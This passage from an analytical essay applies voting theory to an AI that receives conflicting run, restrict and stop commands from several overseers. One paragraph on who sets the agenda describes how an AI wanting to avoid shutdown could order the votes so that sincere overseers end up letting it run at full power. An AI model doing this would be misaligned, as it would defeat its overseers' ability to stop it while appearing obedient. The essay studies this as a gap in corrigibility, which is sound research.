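- Run against restrict is an ordinary majority vote.
- Stop beats either running mode with two or three votes and ties with one.
- Either running mode beats stop only if all three overseers prefer it.

A cycle would require one of the running modes to beat stop, so all three overseers would have to prefer that mode to stop. Each of the other two steps would need at least two votes. Any two pairs of the three overseers share a member, so at least one overseer would have to support both steps and therefore prefer stop to the mode that beat it, which contradicts the unanimous vote. In the example, stop beats run, run beats restrict, and restrict ties with stop, so stop is the only unbeaten option.

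Blau and Deb's theorem does not apply to this rule because the rule favours stop and so is not neutral. That may be an advantage in an AI whose designers regard a needless stop as the less serious mistake. Overseers still have limited vetoes, because any overseer who prefers stop to a running mode can keep that mode from ranking above stop.

With more options, such limited vetoes become unavoidable and cover more decisions. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, require only that the rule handle any rankings, respect unanimity, satisfy independence and avoid cycles. They prove that when there are more options than overseers, some overseer can veto at least a certain share of the pairwise decisions, and that this share approaches 100% as the number of options grows. The example has three options and three overseers, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it would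 apply if restricted mode were split into two versions.

When there are more overseers than options, a veto may belong to a group. Under the general form of Blau and Deb's theorem, if a designer divides the overseers into no more groups than there are options, the members of at least one group can block any choice by acting together. If the rule also treats overseers alike, every group of that size can do so. With nine overseers and three options, any three overseers who agreed would have a joint veto.

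Relaxing independence while keeping the result fully transitive is no better. A 1987 theorem by Nick Baigent, which Holliday and Pacuit also discuss, weakens the condition. If every overseer ranks A and B the same way in two cases, the result may put A above B in one and tie them in the other, but it may not reverse them. With four or more options and the unanimity condition, exactly one overseer still has a veto, so the rule cannot treat the overseers equally.

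Holliday and Pacuit avoid all these results by relaxing both conditions together. Under their method, Split Cycle, A defeats B only if A's majority over B is larger than the smallest majority in every cycle that includes the two options. The defeats never form a cycle, and the method treats overseers and options equally. In the example, however, all three majorities are two to one, so no option defeats another and the AI still needs a way to break the tie.

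### How many votes rule out a cycle

A simpler response is to require more than a bare majority before one option ranks above another. Kenjiro Nakamura's 1979 theorem, which *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) restates, shows how much more is needed. Call a group of overseers winning if the result ranks A above B whenever all its members do. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups such that no overseer belongs to all of them. By the theorem, every combination of rankings leaves at least one option unbeaten if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number.

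Each step in a preference cycle needs the support of a winning group. In a cycle of three options, one group prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. An overseer in all three groups would have circular preferences, so if every overseer is consistent, the groups have no member in common. If the Nakamura number is greater than three, any three winning groups share a member, so a cycle of three options can't occur.

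Suppose that A ranks above B only if at least *q* of *n* overseers prefer it, where *q* is more than half of *n* but less than all of it. A winning group then leaves out at most *n* − *q* overseers. For several winning groups to have no member in common, each overseer must be missing from at least one of them. The smallest number of groups that can achieve this is

$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{n-q} \right\rceil,$$

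where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With a threshold of three votes out of five, the Nakamura number is 5/2 rounded up, which is 3, so the rule is safe for two options but not for three. Suppose two overseers rank the options B, C, A, another two rank them C, A, B, and the fifth ranks them A, B, C. Then A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by four to one.

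If the AI requires four votes out of five to prefer one option to another, a cycle needs at least 5/1 = 5 options, the number of overseers divided by the number who can disagree. A cycle of four options has four steps, and at most one overseer can disagree with each step. At least one of the five overseers would therefore have to agree with every step, which is impossible for an overseer who ranks the options from best to worst. Cycles become possible with five options. If one overseer ranks them A, B, C, D, E and each of the others starts one letter later than the previous one and wraps around, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A, each by four votes to one.

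| Overseers | Votes needed | Nakamura number | Most options without any risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Rearranging the formula shows that, to rule out cycles among *m* options, the rule must require more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the votes. That is more than two thirds for three options and more than nine tenths for ten. Exactly two thirds is not enough for three options, as the case of six votes out of nine shows.

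With three overseers, as in the example, there is no threshold between a bare majority and unanimity. Requiring two votes allows the cycle, and requiring all three gives every overseer a veto. Adding a fourth overseer and requiring three votes would make a cycle among run, restrict and stop impossible. The designers would have to require three votes even when an overseer abstains. If the rule required only a majority of those voting, one abstention would leave three voters and the cycle could return.

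A higher threshold leaves more choices undecided. Under the four-out-of-five rule, two options tie if three overseers prefer one and two prefer the other. Nakamura's theorem guarantees at least one unbeaten option, but there may be several, and the AI then needs another way to choose among them. The higher threshold still seems reasonable when the list of options is short and there is an acceptable fallback for ties. It works poorly when the list is long, because the required threshold then approaches unanimity and a lone overseer can block almost anything.

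### The limits of the theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings that don't record how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later showed that measuring strength of preference avoids the theorem only if the measurements can be compared between people.

Overseers can provide more information than a ranking without measuring how strongly they prefer one option to another. They could grade each option as, say, good, acceptable or terrible, and the AI could rank the options by their median grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades, when the number of people is odd. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover such methods. But they depend on the overseers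 using the grades in the same way. If a developer's "acceptable" could mean the same as a regulator's "terrible", the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

The theorem also does not imply that cycles are common. It guarantees only that a rule which meets the other conditions and has no dictator fails for at least one combination of rankings. With *k* options and *n* overseers there are $(k!)^n$ combinations of strict rankings, and *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009) observes that a failure in just one of them might be too rare to matter in practice when *n* is large. If all rankings of three options are equally likely, one such failure has a chance of about one in 2 × 10²³ with thirty overseers. With three overseers the chance is one in 216, but majority voting cycles in 12 of the 216 combinations.

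The theorem also applies beyond disputes between overseers. Kenneth May pointed out in 1954 that one person who compares options by several criteria faces the same problem, with criteria in place of voters. Experiments had found that people asked about options two at a time often gave circular answers, and May suggested that they were choosing the option that was better on more criteria. A single overseer who wants an AI to be useful, safe and easy to inspect could therefore produce the cycle in the example, and then even a dictator would have no transitive ranking for the AI to copy.

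## How the order of votes decides the outcome

Arrow wanted a group's ranking to be transitive so that its final choice would not depend on the path that led there. The majority in the example has no transitive ranking, and its choice depends entirely on the order of the votes. The AI might ask its overseers to vote on two options and then to choose between the winner and the third. *No Way Out* (2025) lists this method, called the amendment procedure, among the common ways of voting in legislatures, academic committees, international negotiations and boardrooms. With three options, it always ends after two votes, and those votes do not reveal the cycle.

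An overseer votes sincerely if, in each vote between two options, it supports the one it prefers. If all three overseers vote sincerely, the option introduced last wins.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| run or restrict | run | run or stop | stop |
| restrict or stop | restrict | restrict or run | run |
| stop or run | stop | stop or restrict | restrict |

In a three-way cycle, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. The winner of the first vote loses to the third option, because it has already beaten the only option it can beat. An overseer who chooses the order can therefore get their preferred option by introducing it last, without changing anyone's preferences.

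### Overseers who look ahead

A strategic overseer considers where each result of the first vote would lead. When the AI holds the vote between run and restrict first, the developer can work out that run, its favourite, would lose to stop in the second vote, while restrict would beat stop. The first vote therefore decides between stop and restrict, so the developer votes for restrict, as the operator does anyway, and the AI ends up in restricted mode. In each of the other orders, a different overseer has the same reason to vote against its favourite.

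| Order | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all vote strategically | Who votes against its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| run or restrict, then stop | stop | restrict | developer |
| restrict or stop, then run | run | stop | operator |
| stop or run, then restrict | restrict | run | regulator |

With strategic voting, the winner is always the option that beats the one introduced last. Only the overseer in the last column needs to vote strategically for this to happen, because the other two vote the same way whether or not they are strategic. But that overseer has to know how the others rank the options.

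Whoever sets the agenda also has to know whether the others will vote sincerely or strategically. A regulator that wants the AI stopped should introduce stop last if the others are sincere and run last if they are strategic. If it introduces stop last and the developer votes strategically, the AI goes into restricted mode, which is the regulator's last choice. If it introduces run last and the others are sincere, the AI runs, which is the regulator's second choice. The same is true of the developer and the operator, so an overseer who is unsure does better to assume that the others are strategic.

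Experiments suggest that people learn to vote strategically, but slowly. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, gave committees a fixed sequence of two-way votes. Their subjects began by voting for whatever they preferred at each step, and strategic voting became more common with experience. Meeting repeatedly with the same preferences encouraged it more than being told how many members held each set of preferences. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* used laboratory experiments to test the common presumption that legislators and school board members vote strategically, and its results contradicted the claim that such voting is ubiquitous. Overseers who argue over the same three options every week would probably learn to vote strategically. In a new kind of dispute, it is safer to assume that most will first vote for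 what they prefer.

### Votes on groups of options

An AI might first ask its overseers "Should I stop?" and, only if the answer is no, ask whether to run in full or restricted mode. The first question sets stopping against the two ways of running, so each overseer needs some way of judging those two as a group.

An overseer can judge a group of options by the best one it contains. An operator that does this votes to keep the AI operating, because it hopes for restricted mode. The developer agrees and the regulator loses, but run then beats restrict in the second vote, so the operator has helped bring about its last choice. A more cautious operator judges the group by its worst option, run, and votes to stop. An operator that looks ahead also votes to stop, because run would win the second vote. The pattern is the same whichever option the AI asks about first.

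| First question | Result if overseers judge a group by its best option | Result if they judge it by its worst option, or look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or keep operating? | run | stop |
| Full operation, or something less? | restrict | run |
| Restricted mode, or one of the extremes? | stop | restrict |

An overseer who wants the AI stopped should therefore have it ask "Should I stop?" first if the other overseers are cautious or strategic, but not if they are hopeful.

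*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) documents an attempt to steer a real committee through votes between groups of options. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Their theory treated the voting rule each member followed as a matter of chance, rather than assuming that everyone would vote sincerely or that everyone would vote strategically. Its predictions therefore depended on how common each rule was in the group.

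A single meeting could go the planners' way by luck, so experiments with laboratory committees matter more as evidence. Plott and Levine concluded from their experiments that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". However, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* claims only that in some range of circumstances, a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling just its agenda. The boundaries of that range were still unknown.

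The agenda may have less influence when committee members can talk to each other. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up to these experiments, observes that the agenda clearly mattered when the rules severely restricted talk among members, but leaves its effect in other settings as an open question. Members who can talk may discover that they share a second choice, or agree to vote together against the chair. Overseers who each write to an AI separately, and hear about the others only through it, are closer to the restricted committees.

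Later experiments give the chair less control. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, a committee votes yes or no on each proposal in a known series, and the chair controls only the order. Chairs still ordered the proposals in their own favour. Members traded votes, which helped the early proposals. They did little to punish the chairs, who returned other members' support more often than ordinary members did. A classroom exercise in Holt and Anderson's *Agendas and Strategic Voting* (1999) is closer to the example. Students vote on which projects to fund, and several agendas produce a voting cycle and excessive public spending. The exercise shows that the effect is easy to produce on purpose, but it does not show how often the effect arises when nobody has chosen the preferences to create it.

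### Settings on a scale

With three options, an agenda can lead to at most three outcomes. It can lead to far more when the options are points on a scale. Suppose the overseers must choose two numeric settings, such as a spending limit and the time between reports, each measured as a change from a default. The developer's ideal is (0, 0), the operator's is (6, 0) and the regulator's is (3, 6). Each prefers settings closer to its ideal, measured in a straight line. The AI starts at (3, 2), a reasonable compromise, and someone proposes three changes in turn. The table shows how far the settings are from each overseer's ideal.

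| Settings | Developer | Operator | Regulator | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3.61 | 3.61 | 4.00 | (starting point) |
| (−0.1, 3.55) | 3.55 | 7.06 | 3.95 | developer, regulator |
| (6.75, 6.97) | 9.70 | 7.01 | 3.87 | operator, regulator |
| (6.75, −6.9) | 9.65 | 6.94 | 13.43 | developer, operator |

Every change wins by two votes to one, yet all three overseers end up much further from their ideals than they were at the start. If the AI then put (3, 2) to the vote again, it would win unanimously, completing a four-step cycle. A person who likes the final settings can keep them by ending the voting before that happens.

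Each change benefits its two supporters very little and harms the third overseer a great deal, but a yes-or-no vote doesn't record this difference. In the first vote, the outcome moves about 0.05 closer to the ideals of both the developer and the regulator, and 3.45 further from the operator's. In the later votes, it moves 6.15 further from the developer's ideal and 9.56 further from the regulator's.

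In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) studied majority votes on two or more numeric settings by people who prefer points nearer to their ideals. He proved that if every point loses to some other point, as is almost always the case, a finite series of votes can lead from any point to any other, including points that nobody wants.

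The remaining condition, that no point is unbeaten, is easy to check for three overseers. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, a point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. For three overseers, the line through any two ideal points is a median line, because at most one ideal point lies off it. If the ideal points form a triangle, these three lines share no point, so some majority always prefers another point to the current one. If all three ideal points lie on one line, the middle overseer's ideal beats everything else, as the median favourite does when preferences are single-peaked.

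The assumption about distance is not essential. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) required only that each person's preferences vary continuously and that no two people's preferences coincide in any small region. Under these conditions, virtually all points generally belong to a single cycle. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions at the edge of the cycle. Similar results hold for a wider class of voting rules.

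*Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (Schofield 1978) asks when a group with smooth preferences could drift along a continuous path on which each point beats the points before it. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs. *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield 1983) works out how many dimensions make majority rule unstable. For an odd number of voters, almost every combination of smooth preferences leaves no unbeaten point once there are two dimensions, and cycles come arbitrarily close to every point once there are three. An even number of voters needs one more dimension in each case. Three overseers choosing two settings therefore have no stable compromise, except by coincidence, while four might have one.

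### How far an agenda can move the outcome

McKelvey's theorem does not specify how many votes a path needs. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) measures this using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The yolk's centre marks the middle of the group's opinions, and its radius shows how far the group is from having an unbeaten point. A single vote can move the outcome away from the centre by at most twice the radius. Moving towards the centre is much easier, because at most two votes are needed to reach any point closer to the centre than the starting point.

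For the three overseers, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle of their ideal points. Its centre is about (3, 1.85) and its radius is 1.85, so each vote can add at most 3.71 to the AI's distance from the centre. The three votes in the example increase that distance from 0.15 to 3.53, 6.34 and then 9.52, which is close to the fastest possible increase. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion in most groups, but note that it is typically larger with only three voters. A sequence of votes can therefore move the AI away from the centre more easily with a small panel of overseers than with an electorate.

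McKelvey's agenda setter also has advantages that a real one may lack. It knows everyone's preferences, and everyone votes sincerely, accepting even a tiny improvement. If each overseer refused any change that brought it less than 0.1 closer to its ideal, all three proposals in the table would fail. An agenda setter could look for proposals that offer overseers larger gains, but it would move toward its goal more slowly.

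Procedural rules can restrict the agenda setter further:

- If it must announce the whole agenda in advance and the overseers vote strategically, the outcome can be at most four times the radius further from the centre than the starting point. The limit here is 7.56 from the centre, so the final settings in the table are out of reach.
- If the current settings must enter the last vote, as parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally requires, the winner has to beat them directly. Only the first of the three changes in the table does so.
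- A cap on the size of each change limits a step towards the centre only to the length of the cap, however far away the step begins. It restricts movement outwards much more, and increasingly so as the distance from the centre grows. In a numerical case with a radius of 1 and a cap of 6, a vote taken at distance 10 can move the outcome outwards by less than a third of what it could without the cap. The last change in the table moves the second setting by almost 14.

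Strategic voting protects the overseers only if the agenda is fixed. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, studied an agenda setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In their example, the setter likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. The current policy is Z, and there are three rounds left. Three voters have these rankings:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
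|---|---|
| First | Z, W, X, Y |
| Second | X, Y, Z, W |
| Third | Y, Z, W, X |

The setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and each proposal passes, although all three voters prefer Z to W. Strategic voters accept these proposals because they reason backward from the last round, when the setter will propose its favourite among the options that beat the policy then in force, and a majority will accept. If the voters reject Y in the first round, the setter still has two rounds to move from Z to Y and from Y to X. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between W, if they accept Y, and X, if they reject it. The first and third voters prefer W to X, so they accept. The voters cannot keep Z because they cannot bind themselves to reject later proposals that a majority of them will want. If the setter had to fix the agenda in advance, the best outcome it could achieve would be X.

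Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite from any starting point exactly when, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. The three overseers' rankings in the running example all meet this condition. If any one of them could choose each proposal as voting proceeded, it would get its favourite within two votes, even if the others looked ahead. But a setter that liked run best, then stop, then restrict would fail if the AI had already stopped. Only restrict beats stop in a majority vote, and this setter prefers stop. It could propose restrict as a step towards run, but strategic overseers would foresee the move to run and vote restrict down.

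With numeric settings, the condition almost always holds in three or more dimensions and typically fails in one or two. An agenda setter can therefore gain power by bundling issues, even ones that everybody regards as settled. The setter also gains power from a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which the setter's power is severely limited because the group can reconsider forever. They conclude that an agenda setter without a natural deadline has a reason to invent one.

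A sequence of votes can reach an option only through a chain of majority wins. Suppose the overseers could also vote to delete the AI, and each ranked this last. Deletion would lose to every other option, so no order of votes could produce it. But votes can still reach an outcome that every voter likes less than the starting point. In the last example, every voter prefers Z to W, yet votes can lead to W because it beats X. If one option is a Condorcet winner and voters are sincere, the order doesn't affect the outcome, because that option wins every vote once it enters the voting.

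### Who sets the agenda for an AI

An overseer can influence the agenda by timing its proposals. Suppose the AI holds a vote whenever a proposal arrives and carries out the result at a fixed hour. The regulator can wait until the developer and the operator have voted on run and restrict, then propose stop just before the deadline. This works only if the other two cannot reply in time. Otherwise the regulator gains only a few minutes, because the developer can propose restrict again, which beats stop.

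The designer of the voting procedure has a more lasting influence. It chooses the rules before any particular dispute, so it can aim for a result only if it can predict the overseers' rankings. That may not be difficult when their jobs determine their interests. A designer can also bias the outcome by accident. For example, it might have the AI always put the "stop" option to the vote last, as a final safety check. With the rankings in the example, sincere overseers would then stop the AI, but if the developer looked ahead, the AI would end up in restricted mode. Putting the current state last, as parliaments do, also has odd results. In a three-way cycle, sincere overseers would leave the AI in whatever state it was already in, while strategic overseers would change its state at every meeting.

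The AI sets the agenda when it draws up the list of options or decides what to ask next. It may be well placed to do this because it receives every overseer's messages. Overseers who see only their own conversations with it cannot easily work out how a strategic vote would turn out, so they may vote sincerely. McKelvey found that an informed agenda setter has almost unlimited power over sincere voters. A conversational assistant also tends to choose each question after hearing the last answer, and in the model of Ali and colleagues this form of agenda control works even against strategic voters.

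An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown could do so by choosing the order of votes, without disobeying anyone. If it asked "restrict or stop?" and then "restrict or run?", overseers who voted sincerely would end up letting it run at full power. It would be hard to say whether the AI had interfered with its own shutdown, since the overseers chose every step by majority vote, and the AI carried out both decisions and told them nothing false. Definitions of corrigibility that concern a single shutdown button do not clearly cover this case, which seems a serious gap.

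The AI can affect the result without any such motive. If it always lists the options from most to least active, the overseers will vote between run and restrict first, then between the winner and stop. Sincere overseers with the rankings in the example will stop it every time. If it lists the options in the opposite order, the first vote will be between stop and restrict, and the same overseers will end up choosing full operation. A programmer could choose either order without realising that it mattered.

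Leaving an option off the list can change the outcome even when there is no cycle. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) notes that groups with many alternatives often narrow them down before the formal vote, sometimes by letting the chairman do it. Suppose the regulator had the more ordinary ranking of stop over restrict over run. Restrict would then be the Condorcet winner, and it would win under any order of votes among the three options if the overseers voted sincerely. But if the AI offered only run and stop, stop would win by two votes to one. The developer and the operator both prefer restrict to stop, but strategic voting would not help them, because in a single vote between two options no overseer can do better than vote sincerely.

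## Commands applied one after another

An AI that uses sequential updating can oscillate with only two overseers and two options. Suppose the developer wants the system to run, the regulator wants it stopped, and each repeats its command whenever it finds the system in the other state. Under the latest-wins rule, the AI starts and stops for as long as they keep sending commands, even though neither overseer has changed its mind or learned anything new. A majority cycle can't be the cause, because a cycle needs at least three options.

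A designer can test whether the conflict comes from the timing of the commands or from the overseers' preferences. The test is to take one command or ranking from each overseer, count them all at once, and see whether the conflict disappears.

| What the overseers want | Latest-wins rule | All counted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: run. Regulator: stop. | switches with every command | tie, 1–1 |
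| Developer and operator: run. Regulator: stop. | switches whenever the regulator and another overseer take turns | run wins 2–1 |
| The three rankings in the example | follows whoever spoke last | majority cycle |

In the first case, the overseers still disagree, but a fixed tie-break, such as stopping, ends the switching because repeating a command does not add to the count. In the second case, the conflict disappears, so the AI was switching only because it applied the commands one at a time. In the third case, changing how the AI handles timing would not produce an option that a majority prefers to every other option.

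The count should use each overseer's current view. If the regulator says "stop" because it found a fault overnight, the AI has a new reason to change state, so the change is not oscillation.

### Four ways to treat a new command

An AI would probably follow latest-wins if nobody chose a rule for it. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) predicts that an AI trained to accept correction would by default accept it from whoever is interacting with it at the time. The essay leaves open what should happen when different users' corrections conflict.

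The AI could also use at least three other simple rules. Under first-wins, it follows the earliest command and ignores any later one that contradicts it. With a running tally, it counts all the commands it has received for each option and follows the option with the most. With delayed obedience, it follows the latest command, but only after a fixed wait.

The table applies the four rules to five overseers who each give one command, and to one overseer who orders apples every day for 364 days, then orders oranges when the price of apples jumps.

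| Rule | Five overseers say A, A, A, A, B | The same five say B, A, A, A, A | 364 orders for apples, then one for oranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-wins | B | A | oranges |
| First-wins | A | B | apples |
| Running tally | A | A | apples |
| Delayed obedience | B, after the wait | A, after the wait | oranges, after the wait |

The latest-wins rule suits the single overseer, but in the group of five it lets one person overrule the other four by speaking last. The tally works sensibly for the five, but the single overseer would have to order oranges another 364 times before they overtook apples, which lead by 364 to 1. An AI that uses the tally therefore becomes harder to correct the longer it is in service.

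A first-wins rule can't oscillate, and people use it for tasks such as booking a room, where a later request should not displace an earlier one. It works much less well for controlling an AI, because even the overseer who gave the first command can't take it back.

Delay is harder to judge because every AI takes some time to react. A millisecond makes no practical difference and ten years would make correction meaningless, but there is no obvious point between them where an AI stops being correctable. Delay alone also does not prevent oscillation. If the developer and the regulator alternate, the AI still starts and stops, only later. A designer could let each new command cancel any contradictory one that is still waiting. But if the wait is ten minutes and the two overseers take turns every five, no command ever takes effect. The result is lock-in, where the AI stays in whatever state it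 was in when the disagreement began.

A designer can also choose a rule between the tally and latest-wins, in which older commands count for less. Suppose each new command multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9. After 364 orders for apples, it then takes seven orders for oranges to change the AI's behaviour. With a factor of 0.99, it takes 68. With a factor of one half or less, a single new command outweighs all earlier ones combined, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never reaches 1, and the rule becomes latest-wins.

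Even with one overseer, it isn't obvious why the latest command should win, and Max Harms includes this among his open questions about corrigibility. The fact that people usually know more today than they did yesterday is a weak reason, because they also forget things, and the same reasoning would let the AI ignore today's command because the overseer will know still more tomorrow. A better reason is that an overseer giving a new command can take earlier ones into account, but not later ones. An even better reason is that an overseer whose old commands always won could never correct a mistake. But this only requires a later command to win eventually, so the AI could still use a short delay or a tally in which old commands quickly lose weight.

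Lawyers have a similar maxim that a later statute repeals an earlier one that contradicts it. One justification is that the legislature presumably knew its earlier law and meant to replace it. This presumption makes sense within one legislature, but a town's new bylaw doesn't repeal a national statute. Similarly, a regulator who says "stop" may not know what the operator ordered an hour ago and may have no authority to cancel it. The case for following the latest command is therefore good when the commands come from one overseer, but much weaker when they come from different overseers.

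### When the order makes no difference

A command can be treated as an update, a step that turns the AI's current state into a new one. Two updates commute if applying them in either order gives the same state, whatever the state was before. Writing $u_c(x)$ for the state that command $c$ produces from state $x$, the condition is

$$u_d(u_c(x)) = u_c(u_d(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If every pair of updates commutes, the order of a longer series doesn't matter, because repeatedly swapping adjacent updates can turn any order into any other. Five different commands can arrive in 120 orders, but a designer has to check only ten pairs.

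Commands that add to or subtract from a value commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. If one overseer raises a spending limit by \$200 and another lowers it by \$50, the limit ends up \$150 higher whichever command comes first. Order generally does matter for commands that replace a value. After "set the limit to \$500" and "set the limit to \$300", the limit is whichever figure came last. The exceptions are replacements that set the same value or change separate parts of the state, as when one overseer sets the spending limit and another sets how often the AI reports.

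Mixing commands that set a value with commands that adjust it makes their order matter again. "Set the limit to \$500" followed by "raise it by \$200" gives \$700, while the reverse order gives \$500. A safety cap can have the same effect. If the limit is \$900 and capped at \$1,000, raising it by \$200 and then lowering it by \$200 leaves it at \$800, because the cap blocks half of the increase. Lowering it first leaves it at \$900.

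An AI that ignored order completely would be hard to correct. If "run" always starts it and "stop" always stops it, the later command determines whether it is running, so the two updates don't commute. A rule therefore can't give every command immediate effect and also ignore the order in which commands arrive. The tally ignores order, which is why it fails the overseer who wants oranges. Keeping to the strictest command received so far also ignores order, but once anyone had stopped the AI, nobody could start it again.

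The designer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping track of the order of each overseer's own commands but ignoring the order between overseers. The AI stores only the latest command from each overseer and counts those commands. Five overseers who say A, A, A, A, B get A regardless of the order in which they speak, and the single overseer gets oranges on the first day it asks for them. Repeating a command has no effect, because it replaces the stored command with an identical one.

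If the AI keeps its current state when the count is tied, the result again depends on the order of the commands. Suppose the developer says "run" and the regulator then says "stop". The AI runs after the first command and keeps running after the second, because the count is tied 1–1. If the regulator had spoken first, the AI would have stayed stopped. A tie-break that always picks the same option avoids this dependence on order.

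Under this rule, the overseers can correct the AI as a group, but no single overseer can. The overseer who says B may be the only one who has noticed that A is dangerous, but repeating the command, however urgently, won't change the 4–1 count. With three or more options, counting the overseers' rankings could also produce a majority cycle.

Old entries are also a problem, because an operator's "run" would still count two years after the operator last looked at the system. The designer could make entries expire, but then the result could change without anyone giving a new command. If two overseers want the AI to run and one wants it stopped, "run" leads until one of the "run" entries expires, and the count is then tied.

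### Voting windows

The AI could collect commands during a voting window and count them together when the window closes, instead of keeping a permanent list. The order of commands within a window doesn't affect the count. Each window's decision replaces the previous one.

The result can depend on when the windows begin and end. Suppose the developer says "run" at 9:05, the operator says "run" at 9:20 and the regulator says "stop" at 9:40. With a single window from 9:00 to 10:00, "run" wins by two votes to one. With half-hour windows, the first closes with two votes for "run", and the second contains only the regulator's command, so the AI stops at 10:00. An outnumbered overseer can exploit this by waiting until the others have voted and the window has closed.

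A minimum number of votes per window would help. If the AI required at least two, it would ignore the regulator's lone command in the second window, but it would do so even if the regulator had just discovered a serious fault.

Ideally, a window would contain exactly the commands that the overseers mean as parts of one decision. Timing is a poor guide to this, because votes in an election belong together even when people cast them hours apart, and two orders given in the same minute may be unrelated. Overseers could instead label each message as a vote on an existing question or as a new question, which would help if they agreed on when someone may open a new one. Without such a rule, an overseer who had just lost a vote could ask the same question again.

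Longer windows gather more of the votes that belong together, but they also delay every correction. With hour-long windows, an order to stop may not take effect for almost an hour. A designer could have the AI obey stop commands immediately, but then any one overseer could end its work.

### Moving part of the way

When a setting is a number, the AI can respond to a command by moving part of the way towards it. If $x$ is the current setting, $c$ the setting an overseer commands and $a$ a fixed fraction between 0 and 1, the averaging rule is

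$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,x + a\,c.$$

With $a = 1$, the AI moves all the way to each new command, which is the latest-wins rule. With a smaller $a$, earlier commands still count, but each new command multiplies their weight by $1-a$, as in the tally that forgets.

Suppose the developer keeps asking for a spending limit of 10, in thousands of dollars, and the regulator keeps asking for 0. If the limit starts at 0, the developer speaks first and $a = ½$, the limit goes to 5, then 2.5, 6.25, 3.13, 6.56 and 3.28. It settles into a steady pattern between a high value $H$, reached after each of the developer's commands, and a low value $L$, reached after each of the regulator's. These values must satisfy

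$$H = (1-a)L + 10a, \qquad L = (1-a)H.$$

Solving the two equations gives $H = 10/(2-a)$ and $L = 10(1-a)/(2-a)$, so the swing between them is

$$H - L = \frac{10a}{2-a}.$$

For $a = ½$, the limit swings between 6.67 and 3.33. A smaller $a$ reduces the swing but slows correction. If the developer gave way and every later command were the same, each one would multiply the limit's remaining distance from the commanded value by $1-a$.

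| Fraction $a$ | Swing between commands of 0 and 10 | Identical commands needed to cover 95% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 8.18 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 299 |

No value of $a$ above zero removes the swing completely. A value of 0.1 might be fine for a routine budget, but it would be useless to an overseer who has discovered fraud and wants to stop all spending.

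Averaging makes the result depend less on the order of the commands, but order still matters. Swapping two consecutive commands $c$ and $d$ changes the result by $a^2$ times the difference between them. For commands of 0 and 10, the change is 2.5 when $a = ½$ and 0.1 when $a = 0.1$.

The effect is larger when the overseers repeat their commands in the same order. Suppose three overseers ask for 0, 6 and 12 in turn, over and over, and $a = ½$. The limit settles at 4.29 after the first command of each round, 5.14 after the second and 8.57 after the third. If they speak in the reverse order, each round ends at 3.43 instead. Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson (2018), in *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture*, derive a general formula that covers this case. For commands $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ in that order, each round ends at

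$$\frac{(1-a)^2 c_1 + (1-a)\,c_2 + c_3}{a^2 - 3a + 3}.$$

With $a = ½$, the last command has four sevenths of the weight, the middle one two sevenths and the first one seventh. With $a = 0.1$, the weights are nearly equal, and the two orderings end at 6.42 and 5.58.

An observer could easily miss this order dependence. If the AI spent money only at the end of each round, its limit would look steady at 8.57, and nothing in its behaviour would show that the same three commands in a different order could have produced 3.43. In both cases, the limit averages 6 over the three steps of a round, which is also the average of the commands. Once the pattern has settled, the average limit equals the average command for any $a$ above zero. Overseers can therefore gain influence by repeating themselves. If the developer asks for 10 twice for every time the regulator asks for 0, the average limit rises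 from 5 to 6.67.

A designer could remove order dependence altogether by shrinking the step over time, using 1 for the first command, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. The setting is then the plain average of all the commands so far. But this is equivalent to the running tally, and the 365th command moves the setting only 1/365 of the way to the commanded value.

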